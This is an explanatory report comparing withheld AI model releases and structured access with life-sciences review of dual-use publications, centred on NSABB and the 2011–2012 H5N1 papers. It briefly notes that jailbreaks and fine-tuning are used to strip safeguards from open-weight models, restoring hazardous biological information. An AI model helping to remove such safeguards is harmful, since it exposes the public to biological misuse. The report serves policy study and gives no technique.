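# Withholding one model from a released AI family, compared with dual-use publication review in the life sciences

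## Partial release of AI models and review of dual-use publications

In July 2023 the technology company Meta publicly released its language model Llama 2 in three sizes. Meta had also trained a fourth size, which it withheld, but *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that model's test scores.

A partial release makes some members of a model family available and withholds at least one. Biologists faced a similar problem earlier. Research on how a virus spreads can help people prepare vaccines, but it can also help someone make a more dangerous virus. Since the early 2000s, journals, advisory boards and governments have therefore had to decide whether to publish certain results in full, publish them with parts removed, or withhold them. The two practices developed separately, and they differ in who decides and what is withheld. Both assume that withholding a small dangerous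 part improves safety somewhat while preserving most of the benefit of the rest.

### Degrees of release

A model family is a set of AI models from one developer that share a design or a name but differ in size, training data or safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. In the Llama 2 family, for example, the publicly released models range from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and each size comes in a plain version and a version tuned for conversation.

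In the fullest kind of release, a developer hands over the model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and pass it on. Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers, and users send it requests through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer can read those requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the developer can also patch a hosted model or withdraw it if a hazard turns up later.

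Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer has no central point from which to monitor use and cannot retract the copies, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The developer can look for indirect signs, such as abuse of its own comparable hosted models or altered copies posted in public, and can try to plant a watermark or fingerprint in the model before release. According to the framework, these measures leave most of the monitoring gap open. Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models. Hosted and open-weight models are both vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safeguards, but users can also alter an open-weight model itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.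 The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that such retraining has already restored access to hazardous biological information. It also describes a technique for genomic models that makes standard retraining less effective at restoring this access, but states that no single layer of protection is enough.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. For a developer worried about one model in a family, who uses the model matters more than the technical channel, so a five-level scale based on users is more convenient.

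| Degree of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | Nothing to the copies already taken |
| Gated weights | Applicants whom the developer approves | Turn away new applicants |
| Hosted access for all (general availability) | Any customer, without vetting | Monitor, patch, restrict, withdraw |
| Hosted access for vetted users | Approved researchers or organisations | The same, with fewer users to watch |
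| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Everything, unless someone steals or leaks the weights |

A single recipient of gated weights can make them fully public by sharing the file, so the large difference in the developer's control is between the second row and the third. Everything from the third row down depends on what the researcher Toby Shevlane named structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea as offering a capability through an interface at which the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. A developer can also move along the scale over time. In a staged release, it publishes the members of a family one after another and studies misuse in the intervals.

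Releasing models less openly has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that open weights help research and innovation, and Solaiman described a standing tension between reducing risk and avoiding a concentration of power in the few organisations that keep the strongest systems to themselves.

### Reasons for withholding

A company may withhold a model because it fears misuse, but also because the model costs too much to serve, performs no better than a cheaper model in the same family, or would earn more as a paid service than as a free download. In each case, outsiders see only that the company has mentioned a model that nobody can get.

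Safety and commercial motives are also hard to separate. Hosted access lets a developer watch for misuse and charge for each request, so a firm that fears misuse and a firm that wants revenue may well choose the same degree of release. Solaiman found that large companies tended to keep powerful systems closed while organisations founded on principles of openness tended to release theirs, a pattern that fits either motive. Even a developer's stated reason may leave the motive unclear. Meta said it delayed the fourth Llama 2 model because it lacked time to red-team it (to attack it deliberately in search of harmful behaviour), which is both a safety reason and a scheduling reason.

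An outsider would need the test results that alarmed the developer, the cost of serving the model, and some record of the internal argument to tell these motives apart. Developers have all of this information and are not required to publish it. Outsiders can only check whether the developer acted consistently, by seeing whether it later sold access to the model it had described as too dangerous or released an equally capable one with no new protection. It is therefore worth recording a stated reason as the developer's claim, without drawing a conclusion about its motive.

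In biology, by contrast, the incentives mostly favour publication. Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, told a National Academies committee that everyone whom the US government expected to spot dangerous research had an interest in seeing it done and published. Researchers need papers for their careers, and their colleagues on review committees may hesitate to obstruct a project for fear of the same treatment. Editors regard restrictions as an attack on a basic principle of science, and funding agencies are reluctant to limit work that they paid for. Withholding a paper therefore goes against the interests of nearly everyone involved, which makes the security reason easier to believe than when a company keeps a valuable product to itself. The same incentives also suggest that biologists will err towards publishing.

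### The Fink report and NSABB

The American system of review goes back to a committee that the US National Academies convened in 2002 under Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its report, the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, appeared through their National Research Council in 2004, and people in the field usually call it the Fink report. The committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern" that informed scientists and physicians should discuss before anyone carries them out or, failing that, before anyone publishes them in full detail. They are experiments that would:

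1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful;
4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change the range of hosts that it infects;
6. help it to escape diagnosis or detection;
7. help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee kept to microbes and their products, and expected the list to grow.

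The report recommended that most of the scrutiny come early. Around 400 institutional biosafety committees already reviewed genetic engineering at American universities and companies. They would review proposals first and pass the hard ones to a national committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The report noted that by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, colleagues may already have heard much of it in conversation or at conferences.

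For the publication stage, the committee recommended that scientists and journals govern themselves voluntarily. It supported NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive under which the government should use classification when it needs to control research results, and otherwise leave the results of fundamental research as unrestricted as possible. The committee rejected an intermediate category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology, arguing that such a vague label would scare scientists away from defensive research and do more harm than the occasional dangerous paper. It also warned that American rules would offer little protection unless other countries adopted them, because the expertise was spread across the world.

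One recommendation was for a national advisory board, which the Department of Health and Human Services chartered in March 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). It first met in the summer of 2005. *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007) describes a board of up to 25 voting members from biology, law, security and related fields, none of them federal employees, plus non-voting representatives from government agencies. The board advises on policy and, when the government asks, on particular experiments and manuscripts, but it has no power to censor. Shea treated it as an open question whether the government itself could stop the publication of unclassified work, and NSDD-189 forbids restrictions on such work when it is federally funded, except as statutes provide. The board's recommendations therefore take effect only if authors, editors and funders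 follow them.

NSABB's most lasting product is its definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC). Much of biology is "dual use" in the loose sense that it has both good and bad applications. DURC is a smaller class: research that, on current understanding, is reasonably expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment or materiel. "Reasonably" excludes the merely conceivable, and "directly" excludes findings that would need much further work before they could be used to cause harm. Harris objected that a test of deliberate misuse overlooks accidents. American laboratories recorded 201 potential releases of dangerous pathogens and toxins in 2015, although none caused illness or spread outside the laboratory.

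When the US government turned the idea into binding policy in 2012 and 2014, it used a similar definition but applied it only to institutions with federal life-sciences funding, and only to work that combined one of 15 listed agents with one of seven types of experiment. Speakers cited in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found this both too broad and too narrow, because it covered some harmless work and missed some that could be harmful. A revised policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports that President Trump rescinded it by executive order. Biosafety officers and researchers at the workshop the paper describes had supported the policy's aims but complained that they could not tell what it covered.

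By then the government had also asked NSABB about AI. NIH's page for the board, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, describes a charge to advise on computational models in biology, including decisions about releasing them and the use of structured access. It lists five voting members, but no meeting after November 2024 and no report from that work.

### The 2007 framework and the possible outcomes

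In June 2007 the board proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research, and it reissued the parts on publication as NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*. The framework presumes openness, and any restriction should be "the rare exception rather than the rule". A reviewer first asks what information a paper contains and how novel it is, then whether anyone could directly misuse it and how soon. If there is no risk, the review stops. Otherwise the reviewer asks who would benefit from the information and when, and weighs the benefits against the risks. In more detail, the reviewer asks what skill and equipment misuse would take, whether countermeasures exist, and whether a malicious reader would need further information that is already available.

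AI policy uses a similar idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes marginal risk as how much a release increases danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. It also cautions that a series of small increases can add up to a large one, which applies equally to journal articles.

The framework lists questions but sets no thresholds, so careful people can work through all of it and still disagree. NSABB's members did in March 2012, when they split 12 to 6 over one of two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) from that meeting states a sharper test. The board favoured unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant and near-term risk to public health and safety, or unless the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify it.

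A review can end in six ways, which the 2007 document arranges under content, timing and distribution:

1. Publish in full and at once.
2. Publish with added context, for instance on the value of the work to public health and the safety measures in the laboratory.
3. Delay publication until a condition agreed in advance holds.
4. Redact, that is, publish the result with specified details removed.
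5. Restrict the audience to people with a need to know.
6. Do not publish.

Redacting a paper makes most sense when qualified people can still get the missing part, but this has been hard to arrange. In 2012 the editors of *Nature* adopted a general policy of neither redacting key findings nor sending them to selected readers. In testimony reported by the National Academies, Philip Campbell of the journal later asked who would hold the data, who would choose the recipients, and how anything sent to a university could stay confidential. Harris explained that American export rules exempt fundamental research only if scientists share it openly, so a redacted paper may lose the exemption, and its authors may then need a licence before they can show the missing details to a foreign colleague. The board itself said in 2012 that some mechanism for controlled access was critically needed.

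Most recorded outcomes up to mid-2016 fall near the top of the list. By Harris's count, the government had sent NSABB six manuscripts in more than a decade, and all six eventually appeared in print. She knew of only two manuscripts that journals had rejected because editors and authors could not agree on redactions, and one of those appeared elsewhere. In a 2011 survey of 127 life-sciences editors, only 11 had experience of biosecurity review.

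Several of these outcomes have counterparts among AI models. Delay resembles staged release, a restricted audience resembles access for vetted users, and withholding one model from a family is a kind of redaction. A printed article, like downloaded weights, cannot be recalled, so a journal editor has to make the right decision before publication. An AI developer can later withdraw access to a hosted model, which people use without possessing it, but ordinary publishing has no equivalent.

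Every decision to withhold a manuscript or a model raises three questions: which criteria the decision-makers used, what got out anyway, and whether risk fell. The criteria include the evidence behind the decision as well as the reason given in public. In a leak, the withheld item reaches people without authorisation. In a reproduction, others independently build something with the same capability. Either can end the withholding period, which is the time between the decision and when others can obtain an equivalent. Whether risk fell is by far the hardest question to answer, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened after a full release, and there is no record of attacks that nobody attempted.

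## The H5N1 influenza papers, 2011–2012

In November 2011 NSABB recommended that journals leave details out of two papers describing modified forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. It had never made such a recommendation before. Four months later the board recommended publishing both papers, and by the end of June 2012 anyone could read them.

### Two studies and a recommendation to redact

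H5N1 had devastated bird populations since 1997. It seldom infected people, and most of those infected had handled birds, but about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections died. Experts dispute that rate because the count leaves out people who caught the virus but never saw a doctor (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). Nobody knew whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. Researchers study this question in ferrets, in which influenza behaves somewhat as it does in humans.

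The US government had asked for this research. In 2006 NIH convened a panel of experts whose priorities included experiments on how bird flu might come to spread from person to person. NIH then funded several projects, including one under Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one under Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who held posts at universities in Wisconsin and Tokyo. The virologist Robert Webster, a panel member, recalled in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that the members paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface".

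Both groups succeeded. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. According to Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, the manuscripts reached the White House national security staff, who took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services. The department then asked NSABB for advice. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, sat on the board at the time.

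On 12 October eight board members began to receive copies by courier, with instructions to destroy them afterwards. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review. They deliberated for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, and made their recommendation on 21 November. The government announced it on 20 December.

The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusion, that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also asked the authors to add an explanation of the work's public-health purpose and their laboratories' safety measures. The government would set up a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

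Members of the board explained their reasoning in *Science* in January 2012 (reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Official Statements*, 2013). They judged the possible harm to be of "unusually high magnitude", because the details might help a person, group or government make a virus that could kill more people than the 1918 influenza did. They also saw a large benefit in telling the world that H5N1 had this potential, so that governments could prepare for a natural pandemic. They argued that publishing the conclusion without the method would secure most of the benefit at much less risk. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first feared that redaction was a slippery slope. He changed his mind when the data and expert analysis convinced him that the experiments were too easy to repeat.

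The board worried mainly about deliberate misuse. It also feared that publication would lead more laboratories to work with the viruses, making an accidental release more likely, but *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this concern as secondary, at least at first.

Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board, did not expect the details to stay secret. "The details of the nuclear bombs got out," he told CIDRAP News (*US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, 2011). He described the recommendation as a request to postpone publication, which would allow wider discussion and give vaccine and drug developers a head start. On that view, redaction could succeed even if the details eventually came out, if the delay was long enough for someone to use it.

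### The journals' condition and the WHO consultation

The recommendation was not binding, and the editors of both journals accepted it only in principle. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written, transparent plan for giving the omitted information to all responsible scientists who asked for it. Philip Campbell of *Nature* said flu researchers had to have the full details, and he began to discuss how they might get them. Fouchier's group "grudgingly agreed" to cut its paper, according to his colleague Albert Osterhaus. In January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind.

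In a statement of 30 December 2011, the World Health Organization (WHO) stressed that the new research must not undermine the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which its member states had adopted that May after years of negotiation. Under the framework, countries where dangerous flu viruses circulate share samples and receive part of the resulting benefits. Both laboratories had received their virus samples through the WHO's network.

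On 16 and 17 February 2012, the WHO brought 22 people to a meeting in Geneva. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka, Keim, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded the studies, as well as representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, the participants read both the full and the redacted manuscripts. They agreed that the genetic data would help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. They preferred full publication, but only after a delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety. They also extended the pause on the experiments.

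Keim and Fauci did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). The US government still officially favored redaction, so the meeting left the two sides deadlocked, as the law professor David Fidler observed in Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

Most of the participants were flu researchers, and two had led the studies. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, thought that this, together with the WHO's interest in protecting its virus-sharing agreement, inclined the group against restrictions. A member of the Dutch parliament complained that the panel had too many virologists and hardly any security experts. These objections cast more doubt on the group's judgment that the benefits outweighed the risk of misuse than on its finding that redaction would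 not work, because the practical obstacles to redaction did not depend on how dangerous the viruses were.

### The votes of March 2012

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and the government asked NSABB to review the new versions in Bethesda on 29 and 30 March. The members read in silence for two hours, then heard from the authors, flu experts, journal editors and public health officials, and received a classified security briefing. All 18 voting members present recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's paper, and NSABB set out the reasons on both sides.

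The majority's first finding was that the data were "not immediately enabling". The twelve concluded from the revised manuscripts that nobody could soon use the papers to endanger the public, because the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic (likely to cause severe disease) and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought that Fouchier's viruses did spread through the air and seemed as pathogenic as the natural strain they came from, which was already known to be very dangerous to humans. They considered Kawaoka's paper less worrying because he had worked with less virulent strains, which helps to explain why the whole board could agree on it.

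The second finding concerned surveillance. The majority argued that health officials who knew which genetic changes mattered could look for them in birds, people and other mammals, and could make better decisions about vaccine strains and stockpiles. They conceded that more research was needed to confirm this. The minority replied that wild viruses might not evolve along the same path as laboratory ones, and that too much attention to these changes could distract officials from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance systems could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it had spread. They accepted that the data might be useful one day but doubted that much of the benefit would come soon.

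The majority also held that preparing for a pandemic depends on international cooperation, which depends on the free exchange of information. If the United States appeared to withhold results that could protect other countries, those countries might share less in return. The minority agreed that cooperation was essential but did not think it outweighed a near-term risk of misuse when the health benefits were still distant.

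Both groups were also found to have worked under rigorous safety conditions. This was reassuring about the two laboratories but had little bearing on what others might do with the published methods.

Even the twelve did not approve Fouchier's paper as it stood. The board asked for several scientific clarifications and said the paper should not include additional information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air. Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result that was not in the manuscript, and CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) suggests that the board had this result in mind. If so, the board recommended publishing the paper without that result.

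The Secretary of Health and Human Services and the director of NIH accepted the board's advice in April, and the director announced the decision in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012).

### New facts and new judgments

Some of the change between November and March came from better information about the viruses. In December, news reports had described the new strains as lethal to ferrets as well as easily transmissible. The revised manuscript would make clear that Fouchier's virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, and killed only those given extremely high doses directly, as Alberts explained in CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). This clarified an experiment Fouchier had already done, but it was new to many readers. The board also saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving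 in the wild, which strengthened the case that the findings would help surveillance. Kawaoka thought his group's explanation of this point had been important.

All 18 members had these facts, and six still voted no. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had seen no new data that weakened the evidence for transmission or suggested that the virus was any less virulent than its natural parent. The split therefore came from different judgments about how much the survival of some ferrets revealed about the danger to people, and how soon a benefit had to arrive to count against a risk. According to Keim, even the twelve who voted for publication were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was.

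The members also had fewer options than in November, when they could recommend redaction. By March, officials had told them that redaction would not work, so they could vote only for or against publishing the full paper. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data. The vote of 12 to 6 therefore does not show that all twelve members who voted to publish considered the details safe to print.

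Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, maintained that it had not been asked to reconsider its earlier advice, since it was judging revised manuscripts. That accurately describes its task. But the board had unanimously favored redaction in November and still wanted a system of controlled access in March, so the loss of that option probably influenced the result considerably.

### Why redaction failed

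The government had promised to give qualified people the missing details, but it had no way to do so in December and still had none in March. The participants in Geneva had listed what such a system would need: criteria for deciding who qualified, an organisation to apply them, a secure means of delivery, and some assurance that recipients around the world would keep the information confidential. They did not think anyone could settle this quickly.

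The board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Collins told the board in March that export controls, and freedom-of-information laws in other countries, made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. Redacted papers might also have lost their exemption from American export rules. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, would have seen redaction as a decision to keep the information from them. Keim said that everyone had disliked the plan, including the government, and that the government "couldn't figure out how to do it".

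The Dutch government did manage controlled sharing once, when it issued a licence, under strict conditions, that allowed a small group of experts to see details of Fouchier's work at the Geneva meeting. This was feasible because the recipients were few and known in advance. But laboratories that monitor influenza are spread across the world, and nobody could have drawn up a full list of them at short notice.

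Redaction might have given little protection even with a working mechanism. Both groups had used well-known methods, and some participants in Geneva thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details. Casadevall had instead argued that, because the work was easy to repeat, the journals should not print a recipe. Both arguments can be sound, because they apply to different readers. An expert laboratory may not need the details, and a complete novice could not use them. Redaction would mainly have hindered people with enough skill to follow the published method but not enough to reconstruct it.

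The board had no independent estimate of how many such people there were. Fouchier said in March that his group and Kawaoka's had found some of the same genetic changes by different routes (CIDRAP News, *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, 2012). This was some evidence that experts, at least, could reach the results on their own.

NSABB expected that other findings would need controlled access "in the very near future", and Alberts wanted a system in place before the next case. Tiered access of this kind appeared in 2025 for a protein-design study.

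### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, so American approval was not enough for his paper to be published. On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that anyone who wanted to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union needed an export permit (CIDRAP News, *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, 2012). The rule came from controls that cover knowledge as well as goods and are meant to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Since *Science* is an American journal, submitting the final manuscript counted as an export.

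The government had few other options. In a debate the next day, members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, complained that nobody had assessed beforehand whether such research was desirable, and that the country had no equivalent of NSABB (*Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012). Some wanted to suspend publication until security experts had given their opinion. Others wanted the paper published in full, and one argued that terrorists were unlikely to have the specialised knowledge and equipment needed to make such a virus.

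Fouchier believed that the law exempted basic science, and he announced that he would submit the paper without a licence. Doing so could have put him in prison for up to six years. He eventually applied, but enclosed a letter of protest so that his application would not set a precedent, according to the Red Deer Advocate's *Controversial bird flu study ready to fly*. On 23 April officials met scientists and security experts in The Hague, and four days later the government granted the licence. In its announcement, quoted in CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), the government mentioned freedom of research, health and safety, NSABB's advice, and the American decision to follow that advice. The Dutch review therefore added a second legal step, but it was not wholly independent of the American review.

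Kawaoka's paper appeared online on 2 May and Fouchier's followed in June. Counting from the board's first recommendation, the first was withheld for a little over five months and the second for about seven. Alberts had said that both were originally due out in mid-March, so the dispute delayed the first by roughly seven weeks and the second by roughly three months. Keim had hoped to give drug and vaccine developers a head start, but such a short delay can hardly have given them much of one.

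The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the export permit requirement in court as a matter of principle. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled that the researchers had needed the permit (DutchNews.nl, *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit*, 2013). An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in July 2015 because Fouchier had already applied for and received a permit, which left nothing to dispute. The appeal court did not decide whether work like his counts as exempt basic research. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that the government felt vindicated despite the annulment.

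In the Dutch government's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015), two ministers acknowledged that the licence, the state's only legal means of preventing publication, applied only at the end of a project and provided for no early assessment of risk. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a national advisory committee that could assess projects early, but the ministers saw no need for a new body. They left the first assessment to researchers and their institutions, who could consult the foreign ministry in difficult cases. According to Erasmus Magazine, the academy responded that there was "the same uncertainty as before".

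### Criticism of the review

In April 2012 someone leaked a letter in which Michael Osterholm, one of the six who had voted against Fouchier's paper, accused NIH of arranging the March meeting to produce the result it wanted. He thought officials were more interested in getting the government out of a difficult position than in weighing the risks and benefits, though he did not allege a sinister motive. Osterholm directs the University of Minnesota centre that publishes CIDRAP News, but the news staff say they learned of the letter only when *Science*'s news service published it.

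CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises his complaints. He said the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research and had a stake in the outcome. He also objected that nobody who monitored H5N1 in the field had spoken about whether the data would help. He called the security briefing "useless" because it ignored rogue scientists and careless laboratories, and he warned that a further, unpublished result of Fouchier's would soon bring the same dispute back to the board.

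Patterson answered Osterholm point by point in a letter (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). She wrote that NIH had sent the draft agenda to all members on 21 March and had no record of any comment from him. She said that an official from the US Department of Agriculture and a senior WHO official had represented surveillance and control, and that many members had found the security briefing thorough. She also denied that he had suggested other experts to invite, although he had written that he recommended several (Maher, *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*). The meeting was closed, so outsiders cannot easily establish who was right about the agenda.

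Her reply was weakest on independent expertise. She pointed out that the board's members were experts whom the government had chosen for their impartiality, and that they had discussed at length whether the papers would enable misuse. But few of them could have judged from their own experience how hard it would be to repeat a specialised influenza experiment. Relman was also dissatisfied, and said he had not had enough time to assess new data that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

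NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it managed the board and had funded both the research and the work of many board members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted it had crossed his mind that voting against publication might offend the agency that funded him. He said he had followed his conscience in favouring publication of both papers. Fauci called the idea that his institute would take revenge "preposterous". In 2014 Ehrlich proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget, and limiting an agency's part in discussions of research it had funded.

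### Reviewing a finished manuscript

People who disagreed on most other points thought the review had come too late. Relman said that nobody wanted to discuss such questions "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". Keim made a similar point in AFP's *Controversial 'bird flu' edits move ahead* (2011), as did the whole board in its findings of March 2012.

By the time NSABB received the manuscripts, the viruses existed and Fouchier had described his work at a conference. Many flu researchers had also seen the papers, according to Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who thought nobody should have funded the studies. He told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he said. The journals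 published the papers before his prediction of a leak could be tested.

Late review also leaves fewer choices. A funder who sees a proposal can ask for a safer design, require a more secure laboratory, agree on a plan for publishing the results or refuse the money. An editor can only change the text or reject it. An early reviewer of the H5N1 work would have had clear grounds for concern, since Keim counted at least two of the Fink report's seven classes of experiment in it. In 2007, NSABB had recommended review at the earliest stage, but its advice was largely ignored because scientists resisted new procedures they expected to be cumbersome.

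On 29 March 2012, during the board's meeting, the government issued the first of its binding policies on DURC, which required federal agencies to screen the research they funded. The extra work appears to be modest. Fauci said that NIH had found fewer than ten projects in need of further risk management. Holtcamp cites two surveys with similar results. Reviewers in one flagged 2.9 per cent of 3,444 progress reports as possibly dual-use. Reviewers in the other flagged 1.6 per cent of 734 research registrations as possible DURC, but on closer inspection found none whose results anyone could readily use to harm the public. Keim and Ebright criticised the policy for not requiring review by anyone independent of the agencies and researchers involved.

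A reviewer in 2006 would have known that the H5N1 researchers meant to study transmission between mammals, but not whether they would succeed or how dangerous the resulting viruses would be. The Dutch academy therefore recommended repeating the review at several stages of a project. Some results will still be unexpected, and some work will come from countries or funders outside any such policy, so journals will continue to receive papers that nobody has screened. Before those papers arrive, editors need to have a way of sharing details with selected readers.

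## Decisions on 1918 influenza, botulinum toxin and horsepox

No journal carried out the redaction that NSABB first recommended for the H5N1 papers. In October 2013 another journal published redacted papers about a botulinum toxin, but their main warning turned out to be wrong. In three other disputes, over the 1918 influenza virus, the milk supply and the synthesis of horsepox virus, journals published the papers in full.

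### The 1918 influenza virus

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed as many as 50 million people. In October 2005, *Science* published a paper by American scientists who had rebuilt the virus, and *Nature* published the last of its gene sequences. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency where they rebuilt it, wanted to learn why the virus had been so deadly and how to prepare for a similar one.

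Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, had already consulted the directors of the CDC, Fauci's institute at NIH and the federal Office of Biotechnology Activities. All three thought the benefits far outweighed the risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. Shortly before publication, however, Michael Leavitt, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, insisted that NSABB examine the work. Kennedy called this an "11th-hour intervention". The board, which had first met only that summer, unanimously recommended publication and asked for an accompanying editorial on the security implications.

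In *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (2005), Anthony Fauci and CDC director Julie Gerberding gave the official case for publishing. They argued that the techniques were not new and that anyone with the will and means could already use them. They also argued that a worldwide ban on such research would be impossible to enforce, and that open results would help scientists recognise dangerous changes in H5N1. They concluded that "certain benefits" far outweighed "theoretical risks". That contrast was too strong, because most of the benefits they described were things the research might one day make possible.

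The existing defences gave officials a better argument. In the CDC's *Reconstruction of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic Virus*, they explained that some people still had partial immunity to viruses of this kind, that two types of antiviral drug worked against similar viruses, and that the current flu vaccine gave mice some protection. They also denied that the paper was a blueprint for terrorists.

The government restricted access to the virus instead of the paper. The CDC added the virus to the list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer it regulates. It had no plans to send samples to other institutions but would consider letting outside scientists work with the virus on site. These rules applied to laboratories in the United States, but anyone in the world could read the papers.

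In the accompanying editorial, the Nobel laureate Phillip Sharp suggested that the public could be reassured by the review because government agencies, scientists and the journal had all taken part in the decision. A week later Kennedy wrote that he would have published the paper even if NSABB had objected, unless the government had classified it. He relied on NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on fundamental research.

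Kennedy also thought the board should write general principles and not review individual papers. As Shea pointed out, its charter allowed it to give guidance on specific experiments, but only if they were new in kind or especially complex. People could therefore disagree about whether this paper qualified, and about whether the board's guidance extended to publication at all. A negative vote might have achieved little anyway, because *Nature*, a British journal, could have printed the gene sequences whatever an American board advised *Science* to do.

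Kennedy's complaint about timing was fair, because several of the authors worked for the federal government and the department could have learned of the project and consulted the board much sooner. In a 2012 *Nature* article that Scientific American reprinted, Paul Keim, who chaired NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, said he wished the board had had more time with the 1918 papers, which raised many of the same issues. He regretted the decision partly because a longer debate might have affected policy.

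### Botulinum toxin in the milk supply

The department had lost a similar argument that June. Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford University, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, had analysed how terrorists might contaminate American milk with botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known. They estimated that an attack could poison hundreds of thousands of people and assessed measures to prevent one. They concluded that the government's voluntary guidelines for the dairy industry were too weak for such a serious threat.

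The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) had accepted the paper when the Department of Health and Human Services asked it not to publish. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary, called the paper a "road map for terrorists" in a letter quoted in Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry*. PNAS held the paper for four weeks and published it on 28 June 2005, as The Scientist reported in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all*. In an accompanying editorial, Bruce Alberts, then president of the Academy and later the editor of *Science* during the H5N1 dispute, explained that the journal had decided to print the article "as originally accepted".

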